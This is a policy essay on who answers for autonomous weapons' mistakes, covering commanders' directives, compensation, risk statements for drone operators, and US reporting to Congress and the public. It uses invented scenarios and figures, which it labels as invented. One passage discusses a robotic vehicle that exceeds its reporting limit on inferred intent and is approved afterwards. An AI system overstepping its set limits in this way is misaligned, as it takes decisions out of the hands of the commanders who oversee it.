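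The directive would describe the weapon, the conditions and missions for which it is authorised, the commander's attitude to risk and the records the weapon must keep. It would also separate the behaviour the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. Devitt holds that a commander can be responsible only if he decides freely, knows the relevant facts and is capable of the job. His signature would not be enough if he had only partial information, just as a patient's consent is doubtful if the doctor withheld something important.

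In the case of the farmer's death, such a document would help a court establish what the commander knew. He could hardly plead ignorance if it included a warning about tractors with raised loaders, and if it didn't, investigators would turn to whoever had left the warning out. But a commander who signs a long document shortly before a battle could become another crumple zone. Devitt also acknowledges plenty of evidence that medical directives aren't linked to important outcomes. Drones can't change their minds as patients do, but conditions on a battlefield change at least as quickly as an illness does.

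*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a different idea. The paper starts from mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. A machine would have the same freedom within the commander's intent. Accountability would rest on the controls and norms of the whole human–machine team, with less emphasis on whether one person could intervene. It rejects the idea of a responsibility gap because people always make a chain of decisions before a weapon is deployed.

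Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it goes ahead. The commander approves the detour partway through, and Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success.

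An armed drone that exceeded its limits because it had inferred what the commander wanted would be much more worrying than an ambulance that did the same, and approval afterwards would not help the person the drone had hit. A chain of decisions can show that people contributed to a death, but not that any of them had the knowledge or intent that a criminal court requires. Nor can the court hold a team's norms criminally responsible.

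### Answering for the balance of errors

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, looks for responsibility among the people who decide which errors to accept. In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see a white van. Any rule for acting on this will either miss some real threats or harm some innocent drivers. Santoro thinks institutions should settle the balance between these errors in advance, in line with doctrine and law, because an operator under fire can't do so consistently. Santoro wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

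Suppose that a stricter setting would have reduced the drone unit's monthly proposals from 392 lawful targets and 8 wrong ones to 360 lawful and 3 wrong. Whoever kept the looser setting accepted five more wrong proposals a month in exchange for 32 more lawful targets. That person had time to think and could see both numbers. Matthias describes a similar choice in a cancer test whose programmers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Matthias thinks a programmer who makes that choice openly can't justly be blamed for the false alarms. Santoro's approach suits weapons better, because it treats the choice as something that people have to justify.

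The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so nobody may choose a setting for its military value alone. Developers may leave the software's default setting in place, in which case nobody has deliberately chosen it. A signed record of the setting and the rejected alternatives would help prevent this.

Santoro would hold everyone in the chain accountable to different degrees, distinguishing honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing as the armed forces already do. An engineer who ignored a known failure would bear more responsibility than one who followed procedure. This is fair, but military courts generally have no authority over a company's engineers. And if everyone acted in good faith, the farmer's family may still find that nobody is liable.

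### A standard for the commander

A commander who uses AI recommendations also needs to know what the law and the army expect of him. An essay on The Cove describes an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended, and whose legal adviser has 30 seconds to respond. The officer asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and has to improvise a procedure because published Australian doctrine doesn't yet define one.

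The essay offers five draft procedures:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander repeats each item.
- The operator flags recommendations that rest on doubtful data or a recently updated model.
- A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal adviser asks five set questions, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.
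- The unit reviews every strike that began with an AI recommendation.

These procedures would help define what a commander "should have known". A commander who ignored a flag about doubtful data would find it harder to claim ignorance, and one who followed every procedure would have a reasonable defence. But under the veto arrangement the drone unit's operators have only 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each of the five legal questions, so the procedures would suit the unit only when it approves each attack. Under the veto arrangement, the commander would have to answer the questions before launch, about a type of target and an area rather than a particular vehicle.

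### Payment without proof of fault

Under every proposal so far, the family could receive nothing if the attack was an honest mistake. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for wartime losses, and that nobody is liable for harm that was unintended and lawful.

In 2016, Crootof argued that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone was at fault. The 2022 proposal covers all weapons, and also lawful acts that harm civilians. Under it, the army's state would owe the farmer's family compensation whether the designer, the operator or nobody was at fault. Courts could still punish people who acted wilfully.

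State compensation best suits a death that many people helped cause, because the state can pay without first settling how much each of them contributed. It might also give the army a reason to choose safer arrangements, though perhaps a weak one. If each wrong attack kills one person and the state pays $100,000 per death, moving from approval to a veto adds four deaths and $400,000 in payments a month. A modern tank costs several million dollars, so a commander could easily accept the extra deaths and the payments for them.

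The family would also have to show whose drone it was, which is difficult when both sides fly similar ones and keep the recordings secret. A duty to investigate and release the relevant recordings may therefore matter as much as the payment. It would also give the relatives some of the explanation that Sparrow thinks they are owed.

### Moving danger from soldiers to civilians

The people who make these decisions rarely face the physical danger. A drone can spare soldiers a dangerous patrol, but if it makes more mistakes than they would have made, civilians bear the cost. Suppose the drone unit replaced crewed patrols, with these invented monthly results:

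| | Civilians killed by mistake | Own soldiers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed patrols | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Drones, with each attack approved | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Drones, with a veto | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If only the total mattered, both drone arrangements would be better than the patrols. But Simpson and Müller would reject the veto, because it doubles the danger to civilians to protect soldiers. To explain why totals aren't enough, they imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. A policy could cut the deaths to 11 by raising the risk for one million of them to 1 in 100,000. Those million people could reasonably object that others are safer at their expense.

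Simpson and Müller therefore require that autonomous weapons expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. If both conditions hold, they see nothing unfair in soldiers gaining more safety than civilians do. Under the second condition, the veto would be hard to defend even if crewed patrols had killed eight civilians a month, because the same drones kill only two when operators approve each attack. The army would have to show that approval wasn't feasible, perhaps because of jamming.

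The law is more permissive, because armies can usually consider their own troops' safety when they decide which precautions are feasible. Some military ethicists also argue that a state may put its own soldiers' lives ahead of those of civilians on the other side, a view that Simpson and Müller reject.

Their test also depends on what would have happened without the drones. If patrols kept to the roads but drones search the fields, farmers may be in more danger even though fewer civilians die overall. If commanders use drones to attack places where they would never have risked sending a patrol, the people living there would otherwise have faced no attack.

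## How residual risk is explained to operators

The operator who failed to veto the attack on the farmer didn't know that a raised front loader could fool the software. The designer and the tester knew about the gaps in the training images and the trials, but nobody had told her.

Before switching on a weapon like this, a crew needs to know six things:

- The operating envelope, and which of its limits the drone enforces by itself. As Just Security notes, policy alone holds some weapons to semi-autonomous use, so a crew may think a lock exists where there is only an order.
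- Known failure modes. An operator with 30 seconds can look for a raised loader, but she can't look for "misidentification".
- Error rates, with the conditions in which testers measured them. The crew is one of those conditions. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, software cues didn't help even alert participants to detect threats better, so the software's own error rate may be a poor guide to how well a crew does with it.
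- What nobody has tested.
- How to stop the weapon, and the point after which stopping no longer works.
- Who accepted the remaining risk, so that the crew can report to that person if the risk looks worse than the estimate.

The error rates are most useful to the commander, who chooses the arrangement and how many drones each operator watches, while the operator mostly needs to know the failure modes and how to stop the drones.

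### Interface and training duties

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers perhaps half of this list. It requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. Interfaces must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface like that might have warned the officer in the second Patriot shootdown that putting the launchers on ready status would fire a missile.

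The armed services must certify that operators have trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. These duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from the senior review.

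The directive doesn't expressly require anyone to give crews an error rate, a list of untested conditions or the name of the official who accepted the risk. A service could read "limitations" broadly enough to include the first two. Its duties apply only to weapons, so they may not cover separate software that puts a vehicle on the operator's list.

No later revision appears to have changed any of this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update, contains no instruction about weapon interfaces. It requires the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to develop and implement a curriculum on what AI can and can't do within 120 days, by 3 October. A general course may be useful, but it won't teach a crew the limits of the particular weapon they operate.

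Crews may need to be told the rules as well as the risks, because even senior officers have misread the rules. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". Pelini thought the policy was stricter than it is, but an operator who believes that someone else must approve every attack may watch her own screen less carefully.

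### Counts and percentages

People easily misread a percentage if they don't know what it is a percentage of. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) provides an accidental example. Seventy adults from a university community, not naval operators, searched sonar images for mines with the help of simulated recognition software. Half of the images contained a mine. On one setting, the software raised false alarms on 6 of 50 empty images and missed 11 of 50 mines. On the other, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines.

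The researchers told one group to expect a false alarm in 12% or 24% "of the trials", but those were percentages of the empty images only. Across all the images the rates were 6% and 12%, so the participants heard figures twice as high as the real ones. Stating the lower rate as "six false alarms in 50 empty images" would have avoided the confusion.

The informed group trusted the software more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same when the setting changed. The uninformed group reported mines more readily on the setting with more alarms. But the informed group was no better at telling mines from empty seabed. Nor did the software help much, since participants who had practised were 84% accurate without it and 81% or 82% with it. These findings are a reason to tell operators the error rate, but not to expect that doing so will reduce wrong attacks.

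An operator also can't work out from a false-alarm rate alone how likely a particular alert is to be right. On the first setting, 39 of the 45 alerts (87%) marked a real mine. Suppose the same software searched 10,000 images, of which only 100 contained a mine. It would find 78 of the mines and raise 1,188 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alerts would be right.

In the 1990s the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people, including doctors, solve problems of this kind much more often when they get the figures as counts rather than percentages. Their evidence comes mainly from written problems, many about medical tests, and it is unclear how much counts would help an operator with 30 seconds to decide. Still, writing "8 in 400" takes no extra effort, and it reminds a commander to ask which 400 cases were counted.

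### Confidence labels and frequent warnings

Software can also attach a confidence level to each proposal. These levels are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the proposals marked 90% certain are right. In principle, calibrated levels would show a busy operator which proposals to check.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 simulated missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students were also told whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. This brought no overall benefit. When told the software was "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice and took longer to decide.

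Other results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which continually updated confidence levels reduced automation bias. But many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. In experiments where people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, confidence information didn't help, whether it was given as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1.

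Suppose the drone unit's software marks 40 of its 400 proposals as doubtful, and these include six of the eight wrong ones. Operators who veto all 40 prevent six wrong attacks and lose 34 lawful ones. That may be a good trade, but the software could do the same without an operator by holding back every doubtful proposal. The other two wrong proposals are among the 360 that operators have less reason to check. A program trained on few examples of raised loaders may classify one as a gun with high confidence and leave the proposal unmarked.

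Explanations did better in the same experiment. When the software showed which environmental factors it had used and how they affected each option, students used its advice more accurately, decided faster and felt less overloaded. But for a veto, rejecting bad advice matters most. In earlier studies by the same researchers, explanations mainly helped people accept good advice, and in another group's study, explanations made people worse at rejecting bad advice. In a further experiment, explanations didn't fix the tendency to accept errors from highly reliable software, the kind the drone unit has.

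Frequent warnings are another problem. Knocton and colleagues review research on the "cry-wolf" effect, in which operators become less likely to act on alerts, even true ones, when a smaller share of the alerts is correct. The veto arrangement is highly vulnerable to this effect because the drone gives a warning before every attack, and only 8 of the 400 warnings a month call for a veto. A separate alarm for the 40 doubtful proposals would call for a veto in 6 of them, so operators would find it much easier to take seriously.

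### A risk statement for the veto arrangement

The drone unit could give its crews the following statement before they switch to the veto arrangement. The names and figures are invented.

> With software version 4.2 set to "attacks with a veto", the drone attacks listed armoured vehicles 30 seconds after it warns you, unless you veto. You may use it only by day, over open farmland away from villages, with a working radio link. You must stop after four hours or ten attacks, and watch no more than two drones. About 8 in every 400 proposals will be wrong. Operators vetoed 25 of 100 staged mistakes in exercises, so about 6 of those 8 are likely to go ahead. A session of ten attacks has about a 1 in 7 chance of at least one wrong attack. The people most at risk are farmers in their vehicles. The software mistakes tractors with raised front loaders for armoured vehicles, and will probably repeat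 the mistake wherever one appears. The trials covered only ten farms and did not include night, snow or smoke. You can stop an attack by pressing "veto" during the warning or "abort" afterwards, but neither works in the last 200 metres, about four seconds before impact. If the link drops before then, the drone breaks off and flies to the quarry. If any condition above is not met, you may refuse to start or end the session, and must report the reason to Major Price, who chose this arrangement. Anne Halloran, the army's acquisition executive, accepted this risk on 3 August 2026. Her acceptance ends on 3 February 2027, or earlier if the software changes.

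A vaguer statement could cover the same weapon:

> This highly accurate system has passed extensive testing. Misidentification remains possible in some conditions. Operators must stay alert and use appropriate judgment at all times. Senior leaders have accepted the remaining risk.

Nothing in the vague version is clearly false, but it leaves the crew and the commander without a basis for several decisions.

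| Decision | What the full statement provides | What the vague one provides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep going after dark | Nobody has tested the software at night | "Some conditions" |
| Whether to return to approving each attack during the harvest | About 6 of 8 mistakes get past a veto, and tractors cause some of them | "Highly accurate" |
| Whether to give an operator a third drone | A limit of two | "Stay alert" |
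| Whether to veto this vehicle | A raised loader is a reason to doubt the label | "Use appropriate judgment" |
| Whether to fly with version 4.3 | The acceptance no longer applies | Nothing |
| Whom to tell if mistakes increase | Price and Halloran | "Senior leaders" |

The numbers also let the unit find out if the statement is wrong, which would be hard with a phrase like "highly accurate" because almost any count is compatible with it. If about 1.5% of attacks are wrong, five or more wrong ones in 100 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so a unit that counted five would have good reason to think the real rate was higher.

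The full statement is too long to read during a mission, so the crew would have to study it beforehand. The screen could then show only what changes, such as the arrangement in use, the state of the link, and the time and attacks remaining.

### Updates, allies and signatures

A software update can make a good statement of residual risk misleading. Suppose version 4.3 no longer confuses raised loaders with guns but now sometimes mistakes a grain trailer for an armoured vehicle, and wrong proposals fall from eight a month to six. If operators used to catch two of the eight by spotting the loader, they may now catch none, because they are still looking for loaders. Six wrong attacks a month would then go ahead, the same number as before, even though the software has improved.

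The directive calls for new tests after an update, but it does not expressly require that crews receive a new statement or set an interval for the "periodic" reviews of training. The White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That is sensible, but an office in Washington could approve an update without the crew ever being told. A simple remedy would be to lock the veto arrangement until the operator has opened a statement with the same version number as the software.

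Allies may receive no statement of residual risk. The directive applies existing American rules on technology security and foreign disclosure to sales and transfers of these weapons, and gives the recipient no right to see test data. Some secrecy is justified because an adversary could use a list of what fools the software to build decoys. But an ally's lawyers may have to review the weapon, and its civilian vehicles, such as tractors, may differ from those used in testing. The United States could share the operating envelope, the error counts and the untested conditions, and let the ally run trials on its own vehicles. The main drawback of this compromise would be withholding the failure modes, which an operator with a veto needs most.

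Armies can also use a risk statement to protect themselves. If the operator has to sign that she has read the vague version and will "stay alert", investigators can later cite her signature against her, which makes her a likely moral crumple zone. The directive makes the services responsible for certifying training and requires operators to use "appropriate care". It has no specific provision that lets an operator decline to start because a condition in the file isn't met. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but an order to watch three drones when the limit is two probably isn't clearly unlawful.

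The operator's signature should confirm only that she received the risk statement, and the official's signature should accept the risk. If she ends a session because smoke has drifted over the fields, the commander should have to record why he agrees with her or overrules her. The unit should also count refusals. If it records none in 1,000 sessions, operators more likely don't feel free to refuse, though the required conditions may always have been met.

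## How residual risk is reported to legislatures and the public

The drone unit wrote its risk statement for its own crews. Legislators who fund the drones and people the drones fly over wouldn't normally see it. Both groups depend on what the government has to report, and in the United States it reports much more to Congress than to the public.

| Subject | What Congress receives | What the public can see |
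|---|---|---|
| Rules for approving weapons | The directive, and an explanation of any change within 30 days | The 2023 text |
| Approvals and refusals | A yearly list | No official list |
| Waivers of the senior review | A notice within 30 days | Nothing by right |
| Test results | The test office's annual report and any classified reports | The unclassified annual report |
| Civilian deaths | Reports under a 2017 law | The unclassified version, unless the Pentagon withholds it |
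| How often a weapon attacks the wrong target | No dedicated report | Nothing |
| Who accepted the residual risk | No dedicated report | Only the rules on which officials may accept it |

### The yearly list of approvals

Section 1066 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 covers approvals. AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, from an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the section. The defense secretary must report to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the duty ends on 31 December 2029. Each report must contain four lists of lethal autonomous weapons:

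- those that senior officials have approved under Directive 3000.09, with dates
- those that have received a waiver of the review, with dates
- those under review
- those that officials did not approve.

None of the lists has to show where a weapon is in use or how often it has attacked, although the section's title mentions deployment. The drone unit's entry could be a name and a date, which would stay the same if wrong attacks rose from two a month to 20. The lists also don't have to include weapons exempt from the senior review, such as a warship's missile defences, or targeting software that isn't part of a weapon.

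The list of refusals may be the most revealing, but an empty one wouldn't prove that officials approve every weapon. Officials who doubt a weapon may send it back for more tests, which leaves it on the list of weapons under review.

The reports must be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) called this notable for public transparency, but the section does not require publication. A journalist can request an unclassified report under the Freedom of Information Act and may receive it late, with passages blacked out. In March 2026, almost three months after the first deadline, the Congressional Research Service still reported no public confirmation that the United States had such weapons.

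### Notice of waivers

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defense secretary to notify the same committees within 30 days of each waiver of the senior review. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It too is unclassified with an optional classified annex, and again the section does not require publication.

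The section also extends three of the yearly lists to legal reviews, so Congress should learn if Pentagon lawyers reject a weapon, or if someone waives the legal review as well as the senior review.

Under the veto arrangement, the drone unit could attack about 400 times in the 30 days before the notice arrived, and by its own estimate about six of those attacks would be wrong. The notice does not have to include these figures, so a committee could learn that the army urgently needed to stop tanks without learning whether the software was wrong once in 200 attacks or once in 20. The army should already have an estimate of the error rate in its safety file, so adding it to the notice would take little work.

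Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, also found that nobody has to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected, and that a waiver may have no end date. Suppose the deputy secretary grants the drone unit a six-month waiver in March and then keeps extending it. The committees get a notice by April and an entry in the December report. The next December's report covers only the period since the last one, so it may omit the waiver even though the drones are still flying. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver is extended, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. That would be sensible and wouldn't delay the first use of an urgently needed weapon.

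### Reports on civilian casualties

Section 1057 of the fiscal 2018 defense act, passed in 2017, required the Pentagon to report each year on civilian casualties from US military operations. For each incident, the report must give the date, the place, the type of operation and an estimate of the casualties. A 2018 amendment required the Pentagon to publish the unclassified version of the report unless the defense secretary certified that publication would threaten national security.

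These reports are the closest thing the public has had to an official record of harm, but they aren't required to identify attacks in which a machine selected or proposed the target. A strike like the one on the school in Minab could therefore appear in a report without any mention of software. The reports also don't give the total number of attacks, so readers can't calculate the number of deaths per attack.

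Official reports of civilian deaths depend on the armed forces finding out whom they have killed. The Pentagon's report for 2021 counted about 12 civilian deaths, ten of them from one drone strike in Kabul on 29 August. The military at first defended that strike and admitted the mistake only after journalists investigated it. In the air war against Islamic State, the US-led coalition acknowledged roughly 1,400 civilian deaths, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated at least 8,000. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can be wrong, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain all of it.

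The jobs of the staff who do this work have become less secure. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised the forces on avoiding civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that in June 2026 Gallego asked the defense secretary whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's new office for autonomous weapons, had anyone dedicated to analysing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. Without such staff, an army may report few mistakes mainly because nobody has looked for them.

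### The proposed incident repository

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a more direct record in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to Liang, the bill would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) quotes the committee as calling it "a centralized incident reporting repository".

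Near misses could be the most useful records in the repository. When the drone unit's operators approve each attack, they catch six wrong proposals a month and miss two, so a record of near misses would reveal a fault much sooner than a record of deaths. The repository would also combine cases from different units. If ten brigades each reject one proposed attack on a tractor with a raised loader in a month, an engineer can see a pattern that no brigade could see from its single case.

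American aviation has had a similar reporting system since 1976. Pilots report their own errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and makes the reports available to researchers and the public. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. A military repository would probably need comparable protection, since a crew that expects punishment for a near miss has good reason not to report it.

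MeriTalk reports that the House Armed Services Committee's bill instead included a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a draft under which Pentagon staff and contractors could report problems. Incidents would include cases where an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved guardrails, or performs materially worse. Letting contractors report is a good idea because a designer may discover a fault before any crew does.

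The repository had not become law by 8 December 2026. The committee's bill stalled in July, when the Senate withdrew a motion to take it up (BillTrack50, 2026). On 8 December the two chambers released separate versions of the defence bill, and *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that they still differed. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, described the House text as final and 4,110 pages long, but the Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with many others, including one to keep the government funded.

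The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) provides for a "test and evaluation repository", which belongs to the centre that manages the Pentagon's test resources and is not a record of incidents in the field. The same text has a section on the availability of the operational test office's annual reports, which may matter more to outside readers.

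Even if the incident repository becomes law, the public may never see it. Liang's description of the Senate proposal does not mention public access, and the Pentagon would have good reason to classify many of the entries. Congress could ask for a yearly count of incidents by type, which would reveal little about any one weapon. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly, would require the operational test office to publish its testing standards online, with benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines perform together. Readers would then know what a weapon had to achieve, but not whether it met those standards.

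### Public attitudes and blame

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters ask about them in general terms. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% were opposed. An Ipsos poll across 28 countries found 61% opposed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, published that poll in 2021.

Opinion is more flexible when people read about a particular situation. In 2016 Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments in which Americans read different accounts of autonomous weapons. Respondents were much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect US troops, and more supportive of developing them when other countries or armed groups were doing so. A general question therefore doesn't reliably show how people would judge the drone unit, and neither does a scenario that mentions the soldiers the unit protects but not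 the farmers it endangers.

In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, but also blamed its designers and programmers. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about a weapon that attacks surrendering soldiers. Many were willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved.

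Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge a choice between launching a missile that might kill a child and calling off the strike at the risk of a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and 51% about the drone. More than 80% of these participants thought the machine should launch, and a similar share thought the pilot should. But people blamed pilots and machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his choice.

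The studies used short fictional cases, and none tested how people respond to a published error rate. Still, they suggest that the wording of an official report matters. If the army announces that "the system misidentified a vehicle", readers may excuse the officials who chose the veto arrangement and knew the harm it was likely to cause. Naming the office that accepted the risk would make it harder to excuse them.

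### What an enemy could learn

Armed forces have a serious reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew that the drone unit may attack only by day and away from villages could move tanks at night or park them beside houses, which would also endanger the residents. An enemy who knew about the raised loaders could fit them to scrap tractors as decoys. Facts that seem harmless separately can also reveal an operating envelope when combined.

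Secrecy about drones protects less than it seems to, because the enemy sees when they come each day, recovers wreckage and quickly learns whether jamming works. After a few months, the voters who paid for the weapon may know less about it than the enemy does.

An army could tell voters, as it could tell allies, how many mistakes were made and what harm they caused, but withhold the causes for as long as an enemy could exploit them.

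Delaying publication would make it safer to report the causes. Once the unit has replaced software that confuses loaders with guns, describing the old fault would do little harm, provided that no ally still uses that software and the new version doesn't have the same fault. But a farmer needs the warning during the harvest, when a delayed report can't help him. If the army warns farmers to lower their loaders, the enemy will hear the warning too and may build decoys. The army would lose a drone to each successful decoy, but an unwarned farmer may be killed, so the case for warning farmers seems strong while the fault lasts.

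Combining figures from several units makes it harder to learn where or how any one of them operates, but it can also hide one unit's high error rate. Suppose three brigades make 400 attacks each and 18 of the 1,200 are wrong, a rate of 1.5%. One brigade may have made 12 of the mistakes and the others three each, making its rate four times theirs. Congress could receive the separate figures in a classified annex while the public saw the total.

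Independent reviewers with security clearances could check the figures without publishing the evidence. The United States does this for nuclear weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts have access to classified information and publish safety recommendations that the energy secretary must answer. The board can't order the Energy Department to follow its advice, but the public can see when the department doesn't. Reviewers of autonomous weapons would need the original recordings, since a summary from the unit would contain only the mistakes the unit had noticed. They would also need the right to publish their conclusions without the army's approval, with only real secrets removed.

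### A public notice for the drone unit

Suppose the drone unit uses the veto arrangement for the six months that its risk acceptance allows. The army could then publish this notice. All the figures are invented.

> Between 3 August 2026 and 2 February 2027, army drones made 2,316 attacks on what their software had identified as enemy armoured vehicles. Operators supervised the drones and vetoed 84 other attacks. The army permitted these attacks only outside towns and villages. It has confirmed that 22 attacks hit the wrong target, killing 19 people, 17 of them civilians, and injuring eight. The army found 21 of these mistakes by reviewing recordings of all the attacks. An independent reviewer with access to secret records found the other by checking 200 attacks chosen at random from those the army had classed as correct. Beforehand, the army had expected about 36 wrong attacks. It expected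 about 12 if operators had to approve every attack, but judged that requiring approval would let too many military targets escape. The Office of the Army Acquisition Executive accepted the higher risk on 3 August 2026. That acceptance has ended, and operators must now approve every attack unless the office accepts the risk again. Anyone who believes a drone has harmed them or a relative can ask the office to investigate, and it must reply within 60 days.

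The notice leaves out the length of the warning, the hours of operation, the listed vehicle models and the fault with loaders. An enemy could guess from the word "supervised" that the drones need a radio link, but would surely try jamming them anyway.

The comparison with approving every attack may be the most useful sentence in the notice for a legislator. It is probably also the one the army would most want to delete, because it shows that officials accepted about 24 additional wrong attacks in exchange for hitting more targets. The figures come from an estimate that the official who signed should have seen, so producing them would take no extra work.

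The independent check also shows that the weapon may not have done much better than the expected 36 mistakes, even though only 22 were confirmed. The reviewer found one mistake in 200 checked attacks. At that rate, there would be about 11 among the 2,295 attacks that the army had classed as correct, which would bring the total to about 32. Because the sample is small, the number among those 2,295 could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 63. If the reviewer had checked 1,000 attacks and found five mistakes, the estimate would be the same but the range would narrow to between five and about 27.

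Some mistakes may not be visible on any recording. If a crew was trying to surrender out of view of the camera, both the army and the reviewer would class the attack as correct. The notice also leaves out bystanders who died in attacks on lawful targets. A family killed in a house beside a real tank would not be among the 19 dead, so the army should report those deaths separately. Even then, a reader couldn't judge whether each attack was proportionate without knowing what the commander expected to gain from it.

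A reader also could not tell whether the 2,316 attacks achieved enough to justify the risk, or whether crews really kept away from villages. The army could ask the reviewer to check the locations. The military value is harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on plans that the army has good reason to keep secret and on what the enemy would have done with the tanks.

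## Laws, treaties and institutions proposed to govern the steps

The army in the public notice drew up its own steps and accepted the extra mistakes on behalf of people who had no say in the matter. Another army could do the same and publish nothing. The proposals for governing these choices differ mainly in how they answer four questions:

- Who defines the steps?
- Who may raise a weapon's autonomy?
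- Who accepts the risk that remains?
- Who can check?

### What the president ordered

In the United States, the executive branch currently answers the first three questions for itself. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The White House described the update's purpose in one sentence, saying it should keep pace with AI, ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and fit the general aims of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing but doesn't mention levels of human judgment or the senior review. The secretary could probably comply by changing a few words, or by replacing the senior review with something much lighter.

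The White House's stated reasons are that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and became dependent on single suppliers, while rivals fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It also expects AI to protect troops and allow precise operations that spare civilians. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, traces authority from the voters to the president they elect and then down to the soldier.

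There is a serious argument for letting the president decide, since voters can remove him. But they can judge his decisions only if they learn about them, and NSPM-11 has a classified annex. The memorandum also gives no one a right to enforce it in court.

The annual review is useful because software changes quickly. But it covers the policy, not individual weapons, so the drone unit's approval would still have no expiry date. If the definitions changed every year, crews would also need annual retraining.

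NSPM-11 also cancels a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. A framework issued alongside NSM-25 had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. That public prohibition presumably no longer applies, though other policies may still require a person in those decisions.

### One manager for most small drones

Later that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put one official in charge of most smaller drones. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo of 29 June, covers smaller aircraft, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons, and software for autonomy and swarming. It leaves out the largest existing programmes. The drone unit's weapons would probably be in the portfolio, whose manager reports to the deputy secretary and may:

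- set and revise safety certification standards
- decide when a programme may move to its next stage and when a weapon is ready for mass production
- oversee operational testing
- halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows
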